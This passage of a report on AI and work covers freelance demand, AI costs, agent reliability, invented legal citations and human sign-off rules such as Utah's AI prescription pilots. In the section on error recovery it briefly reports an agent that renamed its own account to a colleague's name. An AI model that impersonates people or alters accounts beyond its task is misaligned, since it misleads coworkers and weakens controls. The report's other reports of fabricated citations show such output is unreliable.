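Later data show the effects growing. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared job categories by their rated exposure to AI, with translation rated highest. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. Over the last four quarters, the gap was 9.6%.

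They also asked what made clients choose one freelancer over another. For every quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted each freelancer's contracts from four things: her description of herself, her education and work history, her reputation on the site, and her hourly rate. They then measured how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the first three, which signal skill, fell by 7.8%, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

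Part of the 7.8% arises because the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, so their total falls when demand falls. The rise for price is more informative because it happened while the total was falling. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that by early 2026, the hiring advantage of freelancers with strong profiles had shrunk by 10.3%, and cheaper freelancers were winning 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed kinds of work.

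These clients were still hiring people. They may have thought a cheap freelancer with AI would do about as well as an expensive one, which makes this better evidence that buyers accept good-enough work than that AI replaces people. The study also leaves out everyone who closed their account before March 2026, and it uses profiles from that month rather than from the day of hiring.

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, and some described such bargaining. When one asked why a client was offering less, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client didn't have to try AI for the price to fall. Another freelancer said his community used to refuse to design a logo for less than $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI. Only three of the 30 described price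 pressure directly, so the interviews show how it can work but not how common it is.

### Where the money went

A fall in freelance hiring doesn't prove that clients bought AI instead. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) could track the same firms' spending on both freelancers and AI because he works for Ramp, which handles business spending for thousands of firms. His data cover 2021 to 2025 and include payments to OpenAI, Anthropic and seven freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

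Stevens then compared firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT. The firms with the highest share cut their freelance spending most, and spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut. In the next group the figure was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

Either figure would be a large saving, but neither includes what the firms paid their own staff to write instructions, check results or run the systems. Another weakness of the comparison is that Stevens grouped the firms by their spending in a single quarter. A firm in the middle of a big freelance project that spring would have spent less later even without AI. The heaviest users had spent significantly more in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

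Freelance marketplaces' share of firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. AI's share grew more than five times as much as the freelance share shrank, so firms must have bought most of their AI for purposes other than replacing freelancers.

### What clients still post on Upwork

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. Neither company would want to find that ChatGPT is greatly reducing the work available on Upwork, but some of the paper's figures point in that direction.

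Content writing made up 14.5% of more than 36,000 sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Video and animation, which people rarely ask ChatGPT for, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

The researchers sorted 63 categories of work in the same way. In 43 of them, the pattern looked like substitution, meaning that either people used ChatGPT heavily for the work and the work's share of posts fell, or they used it little and the share rose. If ChatGPT use and the change in share were unrelated, about half of the categories would probably have matched by chance, so 43 suggests a real but loose connection.

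The other 20 categories did not fit. Six gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, perhaps because AI made the freelancers more useful, and 14 lost share despite light use. Web development may be a similar case. Between early 2025 and early 2026 it lost more share than any other category, yet it came up in only 0.46% of the ChatGPT conversations. Clients who want a website may be using coding agents or website builders, which a sample of chats would miss.

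Chin and colleagues call their evidence descriptive. Nobody knows whether the people chatting with AI about blog posts are the same people who used to pay for them. Shares are also hard to interpret because they must add up to 100%, so a category can lose share even while its number of posts grows.

Communications jobs on Freelancer.com, another marketplace, rose 25.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Clients are increasingly looking for unique human creativity*. Freelancer.com attributes the rise to demand for human creativity. But one quarter of growth in a category that includes contracts and manuscript editing is weak evidence against several years of decline in content writing.

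### How often AI's work would satisfy a client

Falling demand shows that some buyers have settled for AI, but not how good its work is. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures quality more directly by testing AI agents on real freelance projects and counting how often their results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

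Suppose a client pays $600 for a project, and judging an AI attempt takes $60 worth of somebody's time. If the attempt fails, the client hires a freelancer after all. Ignoring the price of the AI, this is how the average cost changes:

| Share of projects AI does well enough | Average cost | Compared with hiring a freelancer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $645 | 8% more |
| 21% | $534 | 11% less |
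| 41.3% | $412 | 31% less |

In 13 months, trying AI first went from a waste of money to a sensible habit, at least on these assumptions.

The index uses a higher standard than many buyers do. A client may accept work for $2 that she would have sent back at $600. This helps explain why posts for freelance writing jobs had already fallen by 30% by the middle of 2023, more than two years before any agent could match professionals on one project in twenty. Clients must have been giving AI smaller jobs, doing part of the work themselves, or accepting lower quality.

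### Customer service as a test

In customer service, the company chooses the quality and the caller has to accept it. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, collected prices for answering customer service calls in India, mostly from industry guides.

| | Rupees per minute |
|---|---|
| Human agent, including office and management | 8–20 |
| Voice AI run as a managed service | 4–9 |
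| Cheapest voice AI, without set-up or support | 0.4–2 |

The guides conclude that a human costs four to five times as much as managed AI, but by their own figures a human appears to cost about twice as much, and the two cost ranges overlap. Many of the guides also come from companies that sell one service or the other.

The cost per solved problem matters more than the cost per minute. If an AI call costs 30 rupees and a human call costs 70, and every caller the AI can't help is passed to a person, the AI has to solve at least 43% of problems to save money. If it solves 80%, the average cost is 44 rupees per caller. The company doesn't pay for the extra time spent by the other 20% of callers, who have to explain everything again to a person.

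The saving may not last, either. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that solving a problem with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, as AI companies stop subsidizing their prices. At the rates above, $3 buys 13 to 32 minutes of an Indian agent's time. The forecast assumes vendors can raise prices without losing customers to cheaper models, which is doubtful for a task that doesn't need the best models.

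Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that went too far with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting agents again so that customers could always reach a person. Ravindran and colleagues class this as a rollback, but it was only partial because Klarna kept the assistant. Most customers who want to know when a payment is due don't mind whether a person or the assistant tells them, but Klarna brought people back for customers whose problems the assistant handled badly.

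### Paying people to repair AI's work

Some buyers realize only after receiving the output that it isn't good enough. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarizes figures that Freelancer.com and Upwork gave the *Guardian*. On Freelancer.com, listings for correcting AI's work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Graphic design was the most common kind. On Upwork, such jobs rose 70% over a year.

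That is fast growth from a small base. Freelancer.com's index for the second quarter of 2025 drew on more than 251,000 projects. If that pace held and the 10,760 listings cover the whole eleven months, repairs are a little over 1% of the site's work, which is too little to offset falls of 20% or 30% in writing and design.

Jobs fixing AI output also pay badly, because clients think most of the work is done. One client offered Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, about $500 to fix 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book and expected each to take 15 minutes. The pay would have been generous for that little work, but at Van Linda's rate of $65 an hour it covered only about half an hour per picture, and he turned the job down. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours fixing each card in a tarot deck of roughly 100, in which figures had extra fingers and two left feet.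 A Spanish designer whose work shifted from making logos to correcting AI-generated ones has lost 60% to 70% of her yearly income, according to *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d'IA* (Guillaud, 2026).

Software clients do something similar. A developer told Hasan that clients often build 60% to 70% of a project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior person to finish it. The client does the cheap part with AI and pays a freelancer only for the hard remainder. In this form of partial automation the AI goes first, which suits the client better than the freelancer, who has to work with a draft she didn't choose.

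### Weak models or lasting standards?

Reversals like Klarna's could mean that buyers have standards AI won't meet, or only that the models of the time were poor. The second explanation seems more likely for visible faults. Extra fingers, for example, are a defect of particular image generators. The Remote Labor Index also supports this explanation, since the share of acceptable results rose from one in 40 to two in five.

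Repair listings could grow even while AI improves. If the share of AI images that need repair halves and people make four times as many images, repair jobs double. Telling whether AI is improving would require the number of repairs per piece of AI output, which the platforms' figures don't include. The freelancers disagree with one another. Kym Dunbar, an Australian editor, expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years, and the Spanish designer gives herself "another year or two" before AI matches her at logos and packaging. McConnell thinks that AI still has to be "babysat."

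Buyers' standards can also rise. When every café on a street has a decent AI logo, a decent logo no longer stands out, and an owner who wants attention needs something better. Better AI may supply that too. Van Linda says that clients who were unhappy with AI's pictures now come to him for hand-drawn ones. Some of them may want better pictures, while others may want pictures drawn by a person, however good AI's become.

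In customer service, AI can also be limited by what the company permits it to do. A caller whose $2,000 refund went to a closed bank account needs someone with permission to send it elsewhere. If the company won't let AI do that, because a fraudster could tell the same story, a person will have to finish the call even if the AI handled the conversation perfectly.

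## How far do costly mistakes protect human work?

Expensive mistakes can protect human work even when AI is nearly always right. For example, a company may not let AI redirect a $2,000 refund in case the caller is one of the rare fraudsters. The strength of this protection depends on how AI fails, whether anyone can undo the damage, how often people make the same mistakes, and who pays for them.

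### Average accuracy and reliability

Suppose two AI systems each process 90% of insurance claims correctly. The first gets every typed claim right and every handwritten claim wrong, while the second makes mistakes at random. An insurer can give the first system all the typed claims and have people handle the rest. With the second, the insurer has to check every claim or accept the mistakes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task, and average the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The predictable claims system would score 1 and the random one 0.64, although they are equally accurate.

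In tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, a combined score for consistency, tolerance of changed conditions and the ability to predict failure rose moderately on customer service tasks but barely on general assistant tasks. Accuracy improved much more. But the customer service test had only 26 tasks, and stronger models have come out since.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the harm from mistakes out of the combined score because an average can obscure rare but very costly mistakes. A $5 mistake in one of every ten product descriptions costs an average of $0.50 per description. A $500,000 mistake in one of every million cases has the same average cost per case, but a trial of 1,000 cases would miss it 99.9% of the time. To be 95% confident that such mistakes happen no more than once in a million cases, an employer would need to observe about three million cases without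 one.

So an employer can have good reason to keep a person on dangerous work even after AI has passed every test. But few employers have a record of three million cases for their human staff either.

### How a 1% failure rate adds up

Many jobs require a long series of correct steps. If an AI agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a 50-step job, and the steps are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of getting every step right. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps.

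A failed step doesn't have to ruin the job if the agent notices and undoes it in time. The table shows how much this helps in the 50-step job.

| Share of failures that the agent corrects | Runs left with an uncorrected failure |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 33% | 29% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 2% |

An agent that fails at 1% of steps but corrects 80% of those failures does as well as one that fails at 0.2% of steps and corrects none. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents working on web tasks corrected 66 of 201 errors (about 33%) without help. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used a harder test, in which agents had to continue from the middle of their own failed runs. Without a hint, even the best agents recovered less than 24% of the time. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in both studies.

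Agents often fail to recover from errors because they don't act on evidence of them. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyze 95 failed runs by older systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their errors in time.

They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

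Some actions are easy to reverse. *AgentRewind* (2026) raised success rates on long tasks by letting agents return to an earlier state. But in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95. An agent can't unsend an email, and an agent with no record of a payment it has made may pay twice. Costly mistakes therefore protect human work best when the action is irreversible. An employer can weaken that protection by holding outgoing payments overnight so that somebody can cancel them.

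Repetition can also make a job more reliable without a better model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a puzzle into more than a million single moves. For each move, they sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by a set number of votes. If each answer is right with probability p and the required lead is k, the chance of choosing correctly is at least

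p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. This works when every step has one correct answer and the errors are independent. Voting would help less with a legal argument, which has no set list of correct steps, or with a misleading document that fools every voter.

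### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Even on simple tasks, a model that scores well on a single try can be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

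| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score, although refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

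If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It does better because it tends to fail the same questions every time. That should help an employer, who could give those questions to a person, but they are hard to identify in advance. When a leading model failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on one and answered the other three correctly every time.

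The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results are better evidence about reading charts than about writing contracts. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, worse than any model in the table, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row.

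### A forecast with the protection built in

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to account for the harm from mistakes when forecasting automation. They split 923 US occupations into 2,087 work activities. Four small language models scored each activity from 0 to 3 for how feasible it is to automate and from 1 to 5 for how much harm a failure could do. A formula combined the two into an automation score, and the harm score set its upper limit.

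| Risk score | Example of a failure | Highest possible automation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A typo or a mistaken internal email | 1.0 |
| 3 | The loss of one client | 0.7 |
| 4 | A lawsuit or a major safety incident | 0.3 |
| 5 | A death or a bankruptcy | 0 |

Each task takes the score of its least automatable activity, so a task with four easy activities and a potentially fatal fifth scores 0. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Data scientists scored highest at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70. Only 41 occupations scored 0.6 or more, while just over half scored below 0.3.

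These results can't show that risk protects jobs, because Gao and Huang chose the limits themselves. They call the values heuristic and say later work should adjust them using insurance data. The ranking of occupations hardly changed when they tried looser and stricter limits, but even the looser limits lower the score of an activity that could lead to a lawsuit. The test therefore shows only that the exact size of the penalty matters little.

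The feasibility scores don't measure only what AI can do, either. The scoring instructions assign a 0 to critical moral and legal decisions, which makes their automation score 0 regardless of their risk score. Some low scores also have little to do with costly mistakes, such as the 0 for dishwashers, which is presumably there because a language model can't wash dishes.

The study's best evidence about risk comes from 31 experts in technology, law and management, who checked 100 of the activities. Where the language models disagreed about the risk, their average score was 2.51, while the legal and management experts gave 2.86. People who have to answer for mistakes may be more cautious than a model's estimate suggests, but these survey ratings don't show whom they would employ.

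### Invented cases in court

Mistakes in legal research are expensive and public. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent these decisions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites early tests in which general chatbots gave false answers to most questions about US federal cases. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested specialist tools that search a legal database before answering. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) gives their results by product.

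Later studies counted individual citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested current models on Thai law.

| System | What counted as an error | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Llama 2 | A false answer about a federal case | 58% and 88% | *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* |
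| Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI tool | An answer with false information | 17% and 33% | LawSites |
| GPT-3.5 | A citation to a nonexistent or different case | About 25% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | The same | 1.23% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | The same | 6.57% | Liu and colleagues |
| 13 proprietary models with a search tool, late 2026 | A nonexistent law or section | At or near zero | *NitiBench+* |

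The studies measured different things, so the table doesn't show a smooth trend. The results also depend on the method of checking. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the measured error rate on the same text fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% when the researchers used a newer copy of the register of court decisions. Current models with a search tool seem to invent very few laws, but they can still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, and that mistake is harder to spot.

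Small error rates add up in a legal brief just as they do in a 50-step job. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, 22% of briefs with 20 citations will contain at least one bad citation. At an error rate of 6.57%, 74% will.

Courts have responded with fees, fines and referrals to the bar. Even so, a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Specialist tools haven't ended the problem. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

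More people are using AI and judges have learned what to look for, so the growing count doesn't show that AI is getting worse. But it does show that people still give AI risky work and skip the check despite the threat of punishment. Some of them had no lawyer, so AI didn't replace one. Where a law firm checks properly, the consequences of an error protect the hours its staff spend reading cited cases, but not the hours they used to spend writing the first draft.

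AI may take over part of the checking too. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal text and had GPT-5, now an old model, look for them with search tools. It found 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of the wrong page references. Judging by its scores, about three in five of its warnings were false alarms, and somebody has to look into each one.

### When AI is the safer choice

Lawyers make mistakes too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* gave 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers working without generative AI. Reviewers scored each answer for accuracy, sources and presentation without knowing who had written it. The AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%. The answers date from July 2025, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market-leading legal tools didn't take part.

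High stakes can then be a reason to use AI instead of a person. As the cost comparison showed, the larger the loss from a mistake, the less the saved wage matters. Suppose a missed error in a dosage leaflet costs $1 million, a person gets 1% of leaflets wrong and AI gets 0.5% wrong. AI saves the company an average of $5,000 per leaflet in losses, far more than the $20 it would pay the writer. Gao and Huang's formula doesn't account for this, because it limits the automation of dangerous work regardless of how often people fail at it.

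A better average may not be enough reason to replace a lawyer, however. In the Vals AI study, the lawyers scored lower overall than the AI products but gave fewer answers that scored zero. Some of the products' zeros may reflect technical faults or missing sources, and a missing answer is less dangerous than a confident false one. A firm would want to know how bad each side's worst answers are.

Firms can also let AI handle the easy cases and send the risky ones to people. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, show mathematically why this has limits. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, AI sends 100 to human reviewers, and the reviewers can handle 120. If a new kind of fraud makes AI less reliable and it sends 150 a day instead, the backlog grows by 30 claims a day. In their model, the best policy is to send reviewers more cases when AI becomes less reliable but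 fewer as the queue grows. If too many cases arrive, no policy can keep both the errors and the queue under control. The insurer therefore needs some spare reviewers, but far fewer people than it would need to process all 1,000 claims.

### When somebody else pays for the mistake

Costly mistakes protect human work only if the employer bears enough of the cost. Suppose a debt collector files thousands of court claims. A person prepares each claim for $100 and gets 1% of them wrong, while AI prepares each for $5 and gets 4% wrong. Each wrong claim causes $5,000 in losses. The collector bears $500 of that, and the wrongly accused people and the courts bear the rest.

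| Average cost per claim | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the claim | $100 | $5 |
| Losses to the collector | $5 | $20 |
| Losses to others | $45 | $180 |
| **Total for the collector** | **$105** | **$25** |
| **Total for everyone** | **$150** | **$205** |

The collector saves $80 per claim by using AI, although everyone together is $55 worse off. It would keep the person only if each mistake cost it more than about $3,170. If courts caught one mistake in ten, the penalty for each one caught would have to be about ten times that amount. Liability rules determine how much of the loss the firm bears.

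Similarly, when the people who file a brief don't check it for invented citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do so, as Liu and colleagues explain.

Insurance can also change the employer's choice. A small firm that couldn't survive a $500,000 loss may keep a person on the job even if AI would cause such a loss only once in a million cases. If an insurer covers AI's mistakes, the firm can pay about $0.50 a case, plus the insurer's costs and profit, and automate without risking bankruptcy. If its policy covers employees' mistakes but excludes AI's, the firm has a reason to keep the employee even when AI makes fewer mistakes.

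AI's mistakes are hard to insure because insurers set prices from past losses, and a model released last month has hardly any. Rare disasters are hard to test for because of the same lack of data. One faulty model can also cause losses at thousands of firms in the same week, while a tired clerk usually harms only one. But comparing premiums for the same work done by AI and by people would show how much costly mistakes protect human work, which a risk score from 1 to 5 can't do.

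## What happens when the law requires a responsible human?

The law may require a person even if AI is cheaper, makes fewer mistakes and is insured. How much human work this requirement preserves depends on what the person has to do.

### Four kinds of rule

Licensing laws reserve some activities for qualified people. In August 2025, for example, Illinois passed a law that lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. AI may not counsel clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own, although a therapist may use it for scheduling and notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

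A sign-off rule lets any person or software prepare the work but requires a named person to approve it. Under section 503 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, when a firm audits a company's accounts, the senior auditor on the job must sign the report in her own name. Under section 504, signing doesn't add to her civil liability, so someone other than the signer may have to pay for mistakes.

Other laws give people a role in certain decisions without requiring a signature. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

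These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Garrigues, another law firm. The duty of human oversight itself is unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

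Liability rules make a person or firm pay for harm. One example is Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Under the agreement, the company's terms of service "shall not disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company can still decide how many doctors to employ.

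### Why a signature protects little of the work

Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours. Junior staff spend 900 of them matching invoices to payments and testing samples, managers spend 70, and the partner who signs spends 30. If AI does two thirds of the junior staff's work, the audit takes 400 human hours. The partner still signs, but the firm uses 60% less labor. Auditing standards require enough evidence to support the partner's opinion, but they don't set a minimum number of human hours.

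AI can also reduce the time the signer spends on each file. In the next example, a company processes 960 files a day, and a professional takes an hour to prepare each one. If AI prepares the files, the company needs professionals only to review them.

| Time per file | Files per professional in an 8-hour day | Professionals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (no AI) | 8 | 120 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 40 |
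| 5 minutes | 96 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 2 |
| 15 seconds | 1,920 | 1, working half-time |

Every row complies with a rule that requires only a professional's signature. If it takes four minutes to read a file once, nobody can read more than 120 a day, so in the last two rows people are signing files they haven't read.

Approval becomes nominal when the signer would pass a bad file as readily as a good one. This always happens when signers have too little time, but it can also happen when they have plenty of time and trust AI too much. An employer or regulator can test for it. If 5% of the files are wrong, a professional who reviews 96 a day sees about 96 bad ones in 20 working days. If she sends none back, her signature adds nothing. Planting known errors is a better test because nobody has to guess how many files are wrong.

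Liability gives the company a reason to pay for a longer review. Suppose AI gets 2% of files wrong and a reviewer costs $2 a minute. A ten-minute review catches 80% of the errors, while a one-minute review catches 20%. Leaving out the cost of redoing bad files, the longer review costs $18 more per file and catches an extra 1.2 errors per 100 files. It saves the company money only if each missed error costs it more than $1,500. If customers bear most of the loss, the cheapest way for the company to comply is to have the reviewer sign quickly.

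A client also can't tell from a signature whether the signer could still do the work without AI. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models professionals who keep their skill by working through cases, and lose it if they only approve them. To stop their skill from declining, they must work through at least this share of cases:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how fast people learn and π is how often AI fails. Bauer estimates the share at 75% for software developers, assuming AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiologists, assuming it fails 10% of the time. The share rises as AI improves because people in the model learn only from AI's failures. That assumption is too strong, since a radiologist can also practice on old scans. But a law that required even half this much practice would preserve far more human work than one that requires only a signature.

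Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also considers whether promising damages could show clients that a firm reviews its work carefully, which a signature can't show. A firm whose reviewers catch most mistakes will rarely have to pay, so it can afford to promise more than a careless competitor. But if a client can prove fault only half the time, the firm has to promise twice the loss to compensate the client on average. British and American courts may refuse to enforce damages that they consider a penalty, and some firms couldn't pay that much. Based on rough figures, the promise is large enough in only two of ten combinations of occupation and legal setting in the two countries, British software development and British audit.

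### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is an example of a state suspending a licensing rule in stages. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials can waive state rules for companies with promising AI.

Since January 2026, Doctronic, an AI service, has handled requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. The program covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI checks the patient's identity, the old label and a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew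 a controlled substance.

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a set of approved skin treatments. Nolla and Doctronic both plan to reduce doctors' involvement in their pilots in three stages. The table combines Doctronic's schedule for renewals, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic* (2026), with Nolla's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

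| Physician's role | Renewals | Acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |

Accounts differ on the details. Nolla Health says that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one. It also describes weekly samples in the last stage. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* counts the first 250 renewals separately for each class of drug, which would make the first stage much longer.

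Nolla Health says physicians go from two reviews per prescription to one for every ten prescriptions, a twentyfold drop. They also review every case with a side effect or a transfer to a doctor, so their total work falls by less. Price creates similar pressure in the renewal pilot, where patients pay $4 per request. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, $4 covers at most 96 seconds of her time. A video visit with one of Doctronic's own doctors costs $39.

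The first stage already separates the signature from the work. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work." In a blog post that Medical Economics (2026) quotes, the company similarly argued that an unchanged prescription for blood pressure medicine needs little clinical judgment, "but it still requires review and approval."

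### How good is the evidence for relaxing the rule?

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those cases agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. The company reports 97% agreement because it counts every renewal that either physician approved, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

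Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews using the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the AI collected all the relevant facts. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The plan is for the AI to ask patients whether they have had the right tests. But researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) found nothing in public documents to show that the AI can see the results, and a doctor who reviews only its notes wouldn't see them either.

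Later figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. It also reports that two physicians both disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 reviewed renewals. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than one in 50 of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

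The acne pilot has clearer conditions. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. But even if none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This matters less for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, than it would for heart medicine.

Utah has formally relaxed the rule, but practice has changed less so far. Physicians were still approving every renewal in August, seven months after the launch. The acne pilot's first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling can't begin before December 28, 2026. Each waiver agreement lasts only 12 months, and the draft renewal agreement allows either side to end it at any time.

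They don't override federal law, either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system may count as a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah became stricter about liability while planning to relax the approval rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft renewal agreement preserves patients' existing legal remedies, but that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists. The later acne agreement bans terms that limit the company's liability for harm. The ban makes sense if doctors will soon read only one prescription in ten, because the company will then need another reason to be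 careful.

### Protection for patients or for doctors?

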